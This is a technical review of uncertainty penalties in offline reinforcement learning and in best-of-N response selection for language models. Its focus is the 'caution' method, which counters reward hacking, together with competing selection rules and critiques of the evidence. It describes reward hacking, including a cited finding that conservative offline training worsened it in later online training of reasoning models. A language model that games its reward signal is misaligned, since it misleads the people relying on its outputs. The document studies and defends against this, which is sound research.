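In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024), the agent also practises in a learned simulator. A detector called a Morse network rates each simulated step between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning familiar. The agent multiplies these ratings together and stops the simulation when the product falls below 0.95. If every step were rated 0.99, it would stop after six steps. The same detector supplies the penalty on values and a term that keeps the policy near the data. Removing only the value penalty lowered the total score on twelve datasets by 12.5%, so the penalty helped overall even though the other term already discouraged unfamiliar actions. However, removing it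 raised scores on two of the three datasets that a random policy had collected.

Some refinements change how the penalty grows. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the uncertainty of each unrecorded action with a Q-network that replaces a conventional ensemble. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the distance to neighbouring data points, with a weight that rises from half its base value in dense regions to twice its base value far from the data. It subtracts the penalty from the reward, the placement that Rezaeifar and colleagues rejected. The penalty may have some effect on isolated recorded actions, whose neighbours can be far away, but it doesn't directly lower the value of unrecorded actions.

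A detector can also correctly flag an action as unfamiliar when that action would have been an improvement. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate such actions from other unfamiliar ones. The method adds noise to an action, has a network trained on the dataset remove it, and classes the action as unfamiliar if the result is too far from the original. A second model then predicts the next state. An unfamiliar action earns a bonus if that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state the best familiar action leads to. Otherwise, training pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible value.

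Wang and colleagues report results better than or comparable to those of earlier methods, especially on datasets from mediocre policies, where improvement requires departing from the recorded behaviour. However, their rule depends on predicting the outcome of an action that the dataset doesn't contain. This prediction can be wrong for the same reason as the Q-value, and if it wrongly predicts a familiar, valuable state, the action receives a bonus instead of a penalty.

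### Where the dispute stands

Nikulin and colleagues give strong evidence that RND can detect unfamiliar actions in continuous control, but they don't establish that it does so reliably. Jeong and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every input within some distance of the data must have a low error and every input beyond a larger distance must have a high one. Standard RND fails this test in the hole of their ring of points. A comparison with random actions would mostly miss such a failure if few of those actions fell in the hole.

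The decisive change in Nikulin and colleagues' SAC-RND was to the target, although Jeong and colleagues describe FiLM as a change to the predictor. SAC-RND's final target and predictor also combine state and action in different ways. Jeong and colleagues attribute the fault in standard RND to an architecture that both networks share, so SAC-RND's success fits their explanation better than their description of the method suggests. Jeong and colleagues also report that their cosine-wave target improves both detection and D4RL scores, which suggests that the choice of target still limits RND as a penalty. Whether RND discriminates well enough depends on the design of both networks, and no study has yet settled which design carries over to new tasks.

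### Bonus and penalty compared

The table compares the two uses of prediction error.

| | Curiosity bonus | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | New experience that the agent collects | A fixed dataset |
| Predictor training | Continues during exploration | Usually ends before the policy trains |
| Error over time | Falls wherever the agent keeps returning | Stays the same for each action, but the average falls as the policy moves towards familiar actions |
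| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted trials, which further training can often correct | The agent may give up a good action that the data support |
| Cost of a miss | A useful place may stay unexplored | The agent may choose an overrated action in use, and its value also inflates those of earlier actions |

A bonus is justified when a bad trial is tolerable and its result will improve later choices. This rules out a bonus for a robot that can break itself or an agent that acts only once. The predictor also has to keep learning.

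A penalty is justified when the agent has to act without such a correction and picks the highest of many estimates that are less accurate away from the data. The familiar options must also be good enough. When the data come from a random policy, a penalty keeps the agent close to poor behaviour, which may be why removing the penalty sometimes helped Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's agent. If the agent is choosing between a few options with unbiased estimates and only the average result matters, it should take the option with the highest estimate, without a penalty or a bonus.

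Pessimism during offline training doesn't guarantee safety if the agent later collects new experience online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines this in language models trained for reasoning, where pessimism is a coefficient that keeps the model close to a reference policy. More conservative offline training made reward hacking worse during later online training when the model produced outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

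## Penalising atypical responses when a language model picks the best of many

Like offline reinforcement learning, best-of-N sampling picks the highest of many estimates and has no way to correct a bad choice, so a penalty is justified in both. Best-of-N is simpler because it only ranks finished responses. It does not train a policy on the penalty's gradient or spread overestimated values to earlier steps. Caution, which Yu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, therefore needs only one extra number per response.

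### How caution scores a response

Random network distillation imitates a network with random weights. Caution imitates part of the reward model itself:

1. Let the language model answer prompts from the training part of GSM8K, for at most 5,000 examples.
2. Run each prompt and response through the first ten layers of the reward model, which stays frozen, and record the features that come out.
3. Train a predictor to produce the same features from the same text.
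4. For a new prompt, generate N responses and compute the reward score r and the prediction error α of each. Return the response with the highest r − λα.

The predictor matches the target in width and depth (ten layers), but it is lighter because it uses plain Transformer layers in place of the reward model's specialised ones. Its token embeddings start as copies of the reward model's and are updated during training. Training makes five passes over 5,000 examples in batches of eight, or about 3,100 steps. If the predictor were linear, the signal would fade with enough further training, but Yu and colleagues report no test of a longer or shorter run.

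The training responses are unlabelled samples from the language model, so "typical" means whatever that model usually writes. Yu and colleagues use them in place of the reward model's training data, though they say that reusing the reward model's training prompts would be ideal. However, if the language model usually writes in a way that is absent from the reward model's training data, the prediction error is low even though the reward model's score is unreliable.

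Their description also does not specify how the errors at individual tokens combine into one number. A sum, unlike an average, would penalise a response merely for being long. The difference matters because reward models often overrate long answers.

The method adds little computation. The reward model computes the target features anyway, so the predictor is the only additional network, and it can run in parallel. Training the predictor requires a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

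The reward score and the prediction error have different units, so Yu and colleagues standardise both. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average for a separate set of responses.

The role of λ in the experiments doesn't match the formula. In r − λα, setting λ to 1 would give both terms equal weight, but the results label λ = 1 as the penalty alone. The score therefore seems to be a weighted mix,

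(1 − λ)r − λα,

which ranks responses in the same order as r − [λ/(1 − λ)]α. At λ = 0.8, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. Suppose response A has r = 2 and α = 0.5, and response B has r = 1 and α = 0. The printed formula with λ = 0.8 gives A 1.6 and B 1.0, so A wins. The mix gives A 0 and B 0.2, so B wins.

Yu and colleagues also give the weight used for their main results as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The results fit 0.8, since a separate test of different weights reached almost the same final accuracy as the main results at 0.8 and a much lower one at 0.2.

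### Accuracy on three benchmarks

Every experiment uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model from 2024. The main reward model is a small DeBERTa network from OpenAssistant (OASST), a project that collected conversations and ratings from volunteers. Yu and colleagues chose it because it did better on GSM8K than two newer Skywork reward models, which have 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. With all three reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew.

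The experiment used powers of two from 1 to 512 for N and was repeated three times. A response counts as correct if its final answer is right. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar prompts. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and most of BIG-Bench Hard is not mathematics. In the table, "peak" is the highest accuracy at any N.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
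|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution at N = 512 beats the reward model even at the reward model's best N. This is the most useful result in practice, because finding the best N normally requires examples with known answers. With caution, a user could skip that search and draw 512 responses.

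Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as an "astonishing 15.5% boost" over the reward model's final accuracy. That figure appears to be a relative gain, comparing caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512 (82.6/71.5 = 1.155). When both are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points (13.4% relative), which is still large.

Yu and colleagues also write that accuracy improves monotonically with N, but it falls 1.5 points after its peak. Some of that drop may be chance, since the peak is the highest of ten noisy measurements. However, the 95% confidence intervals, ±0.6 at the peak and ±0.1 at N = 512, don't overlap. These intervals come from only three runs, and they don't report retraining the predictor from other random starts, which could add variation.

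The combined score performs worse on unfamiliar prompts. At N = 512, its accuracy is below the reward model's peak on both MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, so plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N would have been better. The penalty alone does better than the combination on both benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard it is twice as accurate as the combination at N = 512, and on MATH-500 its final accuracy of 11.9% is about level with the reward model's peak.

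Yu and colleagues say that the reward score makes selection worse because the reward model becomes unreliable on problems much harder than its training data. This explains the harm but not why the penalty succeeds, since the penalty contains no estimate of quality. Selecting by penalty alone returns the response that looks most like the model's usual answers to school mathematics problems.

One reason the penalty works at all outside mathematics is that all N candidates answer the same prompt. Prediction error due to the prompt itself is therefore roughly the same for each and has little effect on the ranking, which depends mainly on differences between the responses.

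Low prediction error must also go along with correct answers, because the penalty is useful for more than deciding when to distrust the reward model. If that were its only use, selecting by penalty alone should be about as accurate as picking a response at random. On BIG-Bench Hard, a random response can be at most 17.3% accurate, since that is the reward model's peak over all values of N, including N = 1. Selecting by penalty alone reaches 22.1%. The examples that Yu and colleagues print suggest that answer format is one reason. On GSM8K, adding the reward score to the penalty improves final accuracy by only 0.8 points.

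### Weight, target and depth

The next table shows how GSM8K accuracy changed with λ and compares caution's target with the random target of traditional RND. The second column gives the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, assuming the score is a mix of the two.

| λ | Penalty relative to reward | Caution, peak | Caution, N = 512 | Random target, peak | Random target, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
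| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 | penalty only | 81.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

Yu and colleagues call the method relatively robust to the choice of λ. This is true when λ is at least 0.6, where final accuracy varies by little more than a point. At 0.2 the gain is only 1.3 points, compared with 9.8 at 0.8, so the penalty has to outweigh the reward to help much. The best weight also depends on the task. On BIG-Bench Hard, dropping the reward score altogether doubled the final accuracy, but a user without labelled examples could not have known this.

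Random targets gave a much weaker signal. They raised final accuracy by at most 3.7 points, and every penalty weight tested lowered peak accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target needs "semantic grounding", meaning features that represent something relevant to the task.

Yu and colleagues' comparison supports using reward-model features as the target, but a better random target might also do well, as it did when Nikulin and colleagues redesigned the one in their offline agent. Features from a language model not trained on human preferences might also work, but Yu and colleagues do not report testing them.

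Features from deeper layers worked better. On a subset of 100 problems with 100 responses each, final accuracy was 77% with features from layer 2 or 4, 78% with layer 6, 81% with layer 8 and 84% with layer 10. Each problem counts for one percentage point, so the small differences between layers mean little, but the overall rise of seven points is probably real. The test stopped at layer 10, so the best layer may be deeper.

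### Why closer imitation made detection worse

Yu and colleagues compared lightweight predictors with ones that copied the target's architecture, and found that predictors that imitated the target more closely were worse detectors. The loss in the table is the remaining error on typical data.

| Predictor | Loss | Peak | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight, shared embeddings that keep training | 0.242 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
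| Lightweight, shared embeddings kept frozen | 0.246 | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| Lightweight, its own random embeddings | 0.255 | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| Lightweight, no final linear layer | 0.281 | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Target's architecture, shared embeddings that keep training | 0.127 | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| Target's architecture, shared embeddings kept frozen | 0.127 | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Copying the target's architecture in the predictor halves the loss but lowers final accuracy by one to four points. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to these predictors also reproducing the target on atypical responses. A detector needs larger errors on atypical responses than on typical ones, and a low loss guarantees only that the errors on typical ones are small.

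For example, suppose a lightweight predictor has an average error of 0.24 on typical responses, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error of 0.40 on a strange response. The strange response's standardised penalty is then 3.2. A predictor that imitates its target more closely might have an average error of 0.13 on typical responses, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and an error of 0.17 on the same strange response. Its errors are smaller, but the penalty would be only 1.

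This fits the pattern in simpler settings. Jeong and colleagues attributed missed regions to the predictor and target having matching architectures, and Nikulin and colleagues found that larger predictors matched the target on unfamiliar actions. But a predictor can also be too weak, which may have been the problem for Rezaeifar and colleagues.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Yu and colleagues compare final accuracies but don't report how each predictor's errors differ between typical and atypical responses. A higher loss also doesn't help within the lightweight group, where the predictor with the lowest loss has the best final accuracy.

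They also suggest that learning embeddings from scratch makes a predictor more sensitive to novelty, but that predictor does better only at its peak and slightly worse at N = 512. Differences this small may be noise. The first row appears to describe the same design as the main experiment, but it ended at 82.2% and the main experiment ended at 81.1%.

All six designs still end at least seven points above the reward model alone, so the choice of target matters much more than the details of the predictor.

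### Rules that select less greedily

Other remedies change the selection rule and leave the reward scores as they are. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the candidate's reward score. When β = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

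Huang and colleagues developed a more pessimistic rule, InferenceTimePessimism, and proved that its performance is optimal and doesn't degrade as N grows. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) write this rule as a selection probability that rises in proportion to the score, whereas the selection probability in soft best-of-N rises exponentially with the score.

In the earlier example, the reward model overrated one response in a thousand, and best-of-N with N = 1,000 returned a bad response about 63% of the time. If bad responses score 2 and all others score 1, soft best-of-N with β = 10 gives a bad response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of an ordinary one. For very large N, it therefore returns a bad response 96% of the time. Weighting responses in proportion to their scores gives a bad response only twice the weight of an ordinary one, so the chance of returning a bad response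 is about 0.2%, however large N becomes.

Even if the rare response with a score of 2 really is twice as good as the others, the proportional rule returns it only 0.2% of the time. Yu and colleagues criticise the method for this, writing that it is overly conservative and rarely outperforms best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block co-authored both their paper and the earlier one they criticise.

Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidate responses from a Poisson distribution and then selects the best response. It approximates a rule that limits the KL divergence from the language model's usual output. Yu and colleagues argue that such a limit adds little because best-of-N already keeps the divergence small. Even at N = 512, it is only about 5.2.

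Best-of-Tails chooses between bold and cautious selection for each prompt. Hsu and colleagues scale scores to between 0 and 1 and model the share of responses within u of the top score as u^(1/κ). With κ = 4, about 56% of responses are within 0.1 of the top, and they call this a heavy tail. With κ = 1/4, only 0.01% are, which is a light tail.

Hsu and colleagues argue that bold selection is better when the tail is light, because a cautious rule is unlikely to return one of the rare good responses. When the tail is heavy, best-of-N is more likely to select responses whose extreme scores overstate their quality. The method estimates κ from the candidates' scores and adjusts its rule accordingly. They report better results than either fixed strategy on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

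All of these rules use only the scores, so two responses with the same score always have the same chance of selection. Caution can distinguish between them by their features, but it needs a trained predictor and a sample of typical responses.

Yu and colleagues used GSM8K to compare caution with soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and the regularised sampling that Huang and colleagues proposed. They report that caution resisted reward hacking best, and that combining it with any of the others performed comparably to caution alone. They show these results only as curves and don't give numbers for the margins.

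They did not include majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. This omission matters because voting also favours typical answers and needs neither a reward model nor a predictor.

Softer selection has had limited success in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N with 75 candidates on 60 cases. With one kind of error in the modelled dynamics, soft best-of-N raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were similar with the opposite error. No single value of β was best for both measures under every error, and the paper calls the remedy modest.

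### Drawing fewer responses

Another approach is to keep best-of-N and stop sampling before accuracy falls. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show when that point comes. Best-of-N succeeds on a problem if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Reward hacking then occurs when correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. With few samples the averages decide the contest, and with many samples the spread does. The incorrect side catches up at roughly

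n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The turning point n* is sensitive to small changes in the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 1, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations are instead 0.7 and 1, n* is about 260.

In the model behind caution's theorem, the quality of the selected response never falls as N grows. Here it can fall, because the noise in the score depends on whether the response is correct. To prevent this, a penalty has to lower the scores of the highest-scoring incorrect responses more than those of the highest-scoring correct ones. This suggests evaluating a penalty more directly, by measuring that difference, which matters more than whether the penalty lowers the scores of atypical responses in general.

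The result also limits what Best-of-Tails can infer from the scores. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving as N grows even when the scores as a whole have a heavy tail, provided the correct responses dominate that tail.

The correct responses are not known at the time of selection, so Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct responses. After at least 32 samples, their procedure stops if the lower-scoring group has the larger variance and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. This improved accuracy and saved computation on datasets with reward hacking, but did not improve accuracy on the others.

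Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, choose N from past data instead. Their method needs one response of known quality for each prompt. For each N, it estimates the improvement over a single response and a lower confidence bound on that improvement. It then picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

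Stopping early avoids the damage from a large N but misses any good responses that further sampling would have found. Caution is meant to avoid the damage while still finding those responses. On GSM8K, its accuracy at N = 512 exceeds the reward model's peak accuracy, so it beats stopping at the same N for every problem. A rule that stops at a different point for each problem, such as the one by Yano and colleagues, could in principle exceed that peak too, but Yu and colleagues did not compare caution with such a rule.

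### Ensembles of reward models

Pessimism can also come from disagreement among several reward models. Suppose three of them give one response scores of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.6, and another 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The first response has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9, but a pessimistic rule that ranks responses by their lowest score selects the second, 0.8 against 0.4.

An ensemble of reward models catches errors that only some of the models make. If all of them learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all score an overlong answer too highly, and the ensemble will miss the problem. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues that found ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In the training experiments in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a 14-billion-parameter model trained against an ensemble of reward models also showed reward hacking on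 GSM8K.

Caution doesn't depend on reward models disagreeing about the score, so it could flag an overlong answer that they all score highly, provided such answers are rare. If the language model regularly writes overlong answers, caution would miss them too.

Yu and colleagues reject ensembles because they require too much compute, with each member taking about as much to train as a language model of similar size. This objection is fair for large reward models but weaker for their own experiments, where the main reward model is comparable in size to one with 0.6 billion parameters. They could have trained an ensemble of such models, and it would have made a useful comparison.

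### What carries over to newer models

No other group appears to have published a test of caution, but recent studies show that the problem it addresses occurs with more than one language model and more than one reward model.

Schweisthal and colleagues used the same Llama model on GSM8K with a different OASST reward model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. They stored 512 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems. Accuracy again peaked and then fell as N increased, although the score of the selected response kept rising. The same happened with Gemma-2-2B and with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and stronger model. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using N = 256 often gave worse results than generating a single response.

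Better reward models help, but not always. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses to each problem with leading reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, and best-of-N still lost accuracy in some settings. Incorrect responses often had more variable scores than correct ones, which is the condition under which their theory predicts reward hacking. Most of this evidence concerns older language models such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B.

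Reward hacking persists with some newer models, but caution may not work as well for them. A model that already solves nearly every GSM8K problem has little room to improve on that benchmark. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the best weight on GSM8K gave the penalty four times the influence of the reward. With a more accurate reward model, a penalty that strong could discard good responses, and the best λ would probably be lower.

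Yu and colleagues also limited responses to 500 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other benchmarks, while current reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens before they answer. A single error score for a response that long could easily miss one wrong step in otherwise ordinary text.

Yu and colleagues chose Llama because some other open models may have seen the benchmark problems in training, which would distort the results. This is a good reason, but it means that caution has been tested with only one language model. The researchers expect caution to work on safety and alignment tasks too, with suitable changes. The paper includes no experiment on such tasks, which rarely have a single correct answer to check against.

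## Why an atypical response is not always a wrong one

Caution measures how unfamiliar a response is, but a user wants to know whether it is wrong. The argument for caution depends on a third property, whether the reward model has misjudged the response. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

Yu and colleagues discuss a GSM8K problem in which Mandy borrows $100 at 2% interest a month and repays it after three months. The interest is $2 a month, so she owes $106. The language model is instructed to end with four hash marks and the number. In the table, the response that reaches $106 by the usual route and the one that reaches $105 come from their paper, and the other two are invented.

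| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Adds $2 for each month and ends with the hash marks and 106 | Treats 2% as a yearly rate, a mistake the model often makes, and ends with the hash marks and 100.50 |
| Atypical | Writes a short computer program that adds the interest month by month and prints 106 | Treats 2% as a yearly rate, miscalculates the interest as $5 and ends with a sentence that gives $105 |

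A penalty on atypical responses helps reject the $105 answer. It doesn't help reject the common mistake that ends in 100.50, and it counts against the computer program, which is correct.

The reward model can score any of the four incorrectly. In the paper's example, it scored the unfamiliar $105 response too high and the typical $106 response too low. If it had scored the computer program correctly, a penalty would have made that score less accurate.

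Whether typical responses are more likely to be right depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose that 100 responses to an easy problem include 60 typical right ones, 20 typical wrong ones, 5 atypical right ones and 15 atypical wrong ones. A random response is right 65% of the time, and a random typical one is right 75% of the time. On a hard problem the counts, in the same order, might be 10, 60, 15 and 15. A random response is then right 25% of the time, but a random typical one is right only 14% of the time.

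Some evidence suggests that atypical responses are often wrong. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of reasoning partway and had the model write the rest again. The model reached its original answer again more often when that answer was correct than when it was wrong.

A model's most frequent answer is sometimes wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 responses to each of 128 problems from two mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, the most frequent answer was wrong for between 3.9% and 25.8% of problems, depending on the model. On AIME, which is harder, the range was 3.9% to 75.8%.

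These figures count final answers, whereas caution compares the whole text of a response with responses to other problems. The figures show how often a popular mistake exists, but not how often caution would choose it.

### What the printed examples have in common

Yu and colleagues explain caution with six responses to four problems. Only the three correct responses have the hash marks.

The wrong responses contain ordinary mistakes. In a laundry problem, the response halves the wrong person's load and gets 50 pounds instead of 100. In a problem about a week of bird sightings, the response counts two-day totals twice and gets a daily average of 64.29 instead of 40. Both are otherwise standard step-by-step solutions, and their most visible departure from the instructions is the missing last line. Yu and colleagues say the missing format is the likely reason for the laundry response's high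 prediction error.

The reward model ranked that response first out of 1,000, but the combined score ranked it 996th. The combined score also moved a short, correct response to a problem about a pet shop from 976th to first. If λ was 0.8, then going by the printed scores, the laundry response's error was about one standard deviation above average and the pet-shop response's was about two below. In these examples, caution raised the score of a very ordinary response more than it lowered the score of a very strange one.

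(Readers of the paper may find its scatter plots confusing. They label familiar responses "high pessimism", although a familiar response receives a small penalty.)

Across the six responses, the hash marks appear in every correct answer and no wrong one, so we can't tell whether the penalty depends on format or correctness. A wrong answer with the hash marks and a right answer without them would help distinguish the two.

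### Could a simple format check do as well?

A format check would discard every candidate that lacks the hash marks and return the highest-scoring one that remains. It needs no predictor and no typical data.

Yu and colleagues come close to describing caution this way. They write that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer but some ignore the required format, and that selecting by penalty alone at least filters those out. This filtering raises accuracy only if the grader marks badly formatted answers wrong or if badly formatted answers tend to be wrong anyway. Their description doesn't specify how the grader finds the answer in a response.

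The results on BIG-Bench Hard suggest that the grader often failed to find an answer in the response. The reward model's accuracy there fell to 1.7%, yet many of these tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should do better. A reward model that scores long explanations higher could easily produce this result if the explanations don't end in a form that the grader accepts.

Format could explain the whole gain on GSM8K. Suppose a selected response counts as right 82% of the time if it has the hash marks and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the reward model picks a response without them on a quarter of the problems, its accuracy is 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 40% = 71.5%, which matches its actual accuracy at N = 512. Always picking a response with the hash marks would give 82%, slightly more than caution's 81.1%. The 82%, 40% and one-quarter figures are invented, so this calculation shows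 only that the explanation is possible.

The better results from deeper layers are compatible with both explanations, even though a shallow layer can already represent the hash marks. The detector has to detect that the marks are missing. Each word of a solution without them may look familiar by itself, and a deeper layer is more likely to represent that the solution stopped without its usual last line.

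A fair test could reuse the stored responses and scores, with no further training:

- *Reward with a format check.* Choose the highest reward score among responses with the hash marks. The difference between this and caution is what the penalty adds beyond format.
- *Caution with a format check.* Apply caution to the same responses. If it still beats the reward score, the penalty detects something else that matters.
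- *A random formatted response.* Compare this with selection by penalty alone, which also ignores the reward score.
- *A more lenient grader.* Accept a correct final answer in any format, and see how much of caution's advantage remains.

The second comparison is the most important. Yu and colleagues compare caution with several other selection rules, but not with a format check.

### Why accuracy doesn't measure detection

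Yu and colleagues conclude that caution can be an effective detector of OOD text, but they report the accuracy of the selected responses and no detection score such as AUROC. Accuracy can rise because the penalty detects unreliable reward scores, wrong answers or missing hash marks, so accuracy alone doesn't show which of these it detects.

An overall AUROC for wrong answers also would not show whether a detector responds to wrong arithmetic or only to missing hash marks. Suppose six of ten responses have the hash marks, and five of those six are right. Of the four without hash marks, one is right. A detector that checks only for the hash marks gives the first group an error of 0 and the second an error of 1. Pairing each of the 4 wrong responses with each of the 6 right ones gives 24 pairs. The detector ranks 15 correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong. With ties counted as half, its AUROC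 is 19/24, or about 0.79, even though it never checks the arithmetic. Among the six responses with the hash marks, its AUROC is 0.5, because they all get the same error.

A useful evaluation would therefore measure how well the prediction error separates wrong responses from right ones to the same problem, among responses with the correct format. It would also measure how well the error identifies responses that the reward model scores too highly, which are the ones caution is meant to detect. To support a claim about OOD text, the evaluation would also need responses from a known different source, such as another language model or a different kind of task.

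### Choosing the typical data

Caution treats the language model's own responses as typical and trains its predictor on them without checking whether they are correct. If the model regularly confuses monthly and yearly interest, the predictor trains on many examples of that mistake and learns to predict the reward model's features for it. The prediction error is then low when a response to a new problem makes the same mistake.

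Language models often repeat the same wrong answer, so a correct answer can be the atypical one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems where the most frequent answer was wrong, and found that the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. In their tests on other benchmarks, raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases.

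Collecting typical data from a different language model would remove only some of these habits. When more than one model was wrong on a MATH question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.35 when models chose one of four letters after reading a string of random characters, a task with no correct answer. They infer that models share tendencies as well as knowledge.

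Other choices of typical data have different drawbacks:

| Typical data | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | Cheap, and close in style to the candidates | Includes habitual mistakes |
| Only its responses with correct answers | Removes many habitual mistakes | Needs known answers, and leaves few examples of hard problems |
| The reward model's training responses | Shows where the reward model had feedback | May be unavailable, and may differ in style from all the candidates |
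| Human-written solutions | Mostly correct | A model's normal style may look atypical |

The second option was available on GSM8K, because its training problems come with solutions. Using them would have made caution a partly supervised method, but it would also have shown how much habitual mistakes affect the result. Human-written solutions would work less well on GSM8K, because they contain special annotations around each calculation. A language model wouldn't normally write these annotations, and their absence could raise the error on every candidate.

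The best set of responses to use as the standard depends on what the penalty is for. If the goal is to find where the reward model is unreliable, the natural standard is the reward model's training data, even if they include bad responses. The reward model learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, so it may score a familiar bad response correctly. If the goal is to find wrong answers, a collection of correct responses is a better standard.

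Yu and colleagues move between these two purposes. They introduce caution as a way to avoid responses outside the reward model's training data. In a later case study, they praise it for choosing well-formatted responses that they say score badly because they fall outside the style that dominated those data. If they are right, caution is choosing responses that are atypical for the reward model but typical for the language model. This may improve accuracy, but the penalty was originally meant to avoid such responses.

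### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors have a deeper problem than poor typical data. Their argument concerns detectors built on a supervised classifier and runs roughly as follows:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input comes from a different distribution from the typical data.
2. A classifier learns what separates its training classes. It has no reason to keep information that would separate them from something else.
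3. Detectors that use its features ask whether those features lie far from the features of typical inputs.
4. Detectors that use its output probabilities ask whether it is unsure which known label to choose.
5. Detectors that estimate epistemic uncertainty ask whether the data leave the right model in doubt. More typical data remove this doubt, but OOD inputs still exist.
6. None of these questions is the original one, so better scoring rules, larger models and more data cannot fully solve the problem.

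The argument depends partly on the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) calls an input OOD if its true label is not among the training labels. By that definition, an unusual picture of a known class isn't OOD, even if it comes from a new source. Neither a source-based nor a label-based definition fits best-of-N exactly, because all the candidates come from the same language model and a reward model outputs a number instead of choosing from a list of labels.

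In one test by Li and colleagues, typical images with several valid labels made a classifier uncertain, so it could hardly distinguish them from OOD images (AUROC around 0.6). This kind of ambiguity affects output probabilities but doesn't raise prediction error, because a predictor that imitates a fixed target has no competing labels to choose from.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both typical and OOD images, an advantage that no real detector has. It still couldn't clearly separate the difficult cases, which suggests that the features lacked the necessary information. An RND detector has the same limit if both of its networks receive the same frozen features, as in the robot detectors of Römer and colleagues. Caution's predictor takes the response itself as input, so it can mispredict the target's features on a strange response even if those features look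 ordinary. But it won't necessarily do so on the responses that matter.

Information missing from the features also harms caution less than it harms a general OOD detector, because a difference that doesn't affect the features can't distort the reward score. But two responses with identical features may still differ in correctness, and a user would want to know which one is right.

Irrelevant features are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues found that a distance-based detector improved by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average when it used only the feature directions most useful for the particular out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD data to expect.

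Prediction error can penalize a response for being atypical in ways that don't affect its reward score, because it adds the squared errors on all features. For example, if the reward model's score depends only on the second of two features, a response with errors of 3 and 0 gets a penalty of 9, although its score is unaffected. A response with errors of 0 and 1 gets a penalty of only 1, although its score may be wrong. Giving more weight to features that affect the score might help, but Yu and colleagues don't test this.

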